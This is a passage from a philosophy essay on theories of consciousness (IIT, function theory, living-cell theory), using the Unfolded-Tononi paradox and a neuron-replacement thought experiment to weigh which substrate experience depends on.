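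*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* offers a partial reply by claiming that experience affects what we do, and that we, not our neurons, cause our willed actions. Even if that is true, a feedforward copy would say the same words from a different cause.

Michel (2021) extends the problem to beliefs in *If IIT is true, IIT is false (The Unfolded-Tononi Paradox)*. He imagines a machine that randomly either unfolds your brain into a feedforward network or does nothing. You come out with the same beliefs either way, including complete certainty that you are conscious. Michel concludes that if IIT is true, nobody can be immediately certain of being conscious, even though certainty about one's own experience is one of the theory's axioms.

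A defender of IIT could answer, as the patient might, that experience is itself evidence. Michel expects this answer and isn't sure that it helps, since someone with an unfolded brain would claim the same evidence. Even if the answer succeeds, it can't establish IIT. Tononi's brain has loops, living cells and a normal functional organisation. Reflecting on his experience may make him certain that he is conscious, but he can't tell from it which of the three his consciousness depends on.

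### Simplicity and explanatory reach

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the same evidence, but simplicity doesn't clearly favor the function theory over the living-cell theory. The living-cell theory can be described as the function theory with an added condition, but it can also be stated as briefly as the function theory, as the claim that experience is a certain kind of activity in living brains. The function theory also needs an extra detail, since its proponents must specify how closely something else must match a brain to have experience. Experiments on ordinary people can't settle what level of detail matters, because people are alike in their neurons, their brain regions and the kinds of thing they can do.

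Simplicity may also support a broader conclusion than either theorist wants. Kleiner and Hoel remark that the simplest assumption might be that many physical systems are conscious. They think that simplicity and a good fit with the structure of experience can't replace testing unless experience points to a single theory, which so far it doesn't.

How much a theory explains may be a better guide. Usher and colleagues point out that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has no particular role in human consciousness, and that its processing is largely feedforward. A theory about loops explains why it has no such role, but a theory that relies on living cells alone doesn't, since its cells are as alive as any others. The function theory might also explain it, if the cerebellum doesn't make its information widely available, so this evidence counts mainly against the theory that relies on living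 cells alone.

An account of what living cells contribute would strengthen the living-cell theory most. If some chemical process in neurons explained why orange looks more like red than like green, and no description of the brain's signals did, the doctor would have a reason to think the patient had lost something, whatever she reported. But people's judgements about which colours look alike depend on signals, which the chips preserve. A description of the signals would explain those judgements equally well, so the chemistry would have to explain something about the colours beyond every judgement people make about them, and neither toy theory comes close to doing that.

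The doctor may have to divide his confidence among the theories. Suppose he gives the function theory a probability of 0.5, IIT 0.2 and the living-cell theory 0.3. If the surgeons use chips with the same causal structure as the neurons, he should think there is a 0.7 probability that the patient keeps her experience. If they run her whole brain on an ordinary computer, the probability is 0.5. She would say "bright red" after either operation, but the difference in probability gives him a reason to recommend the chips.
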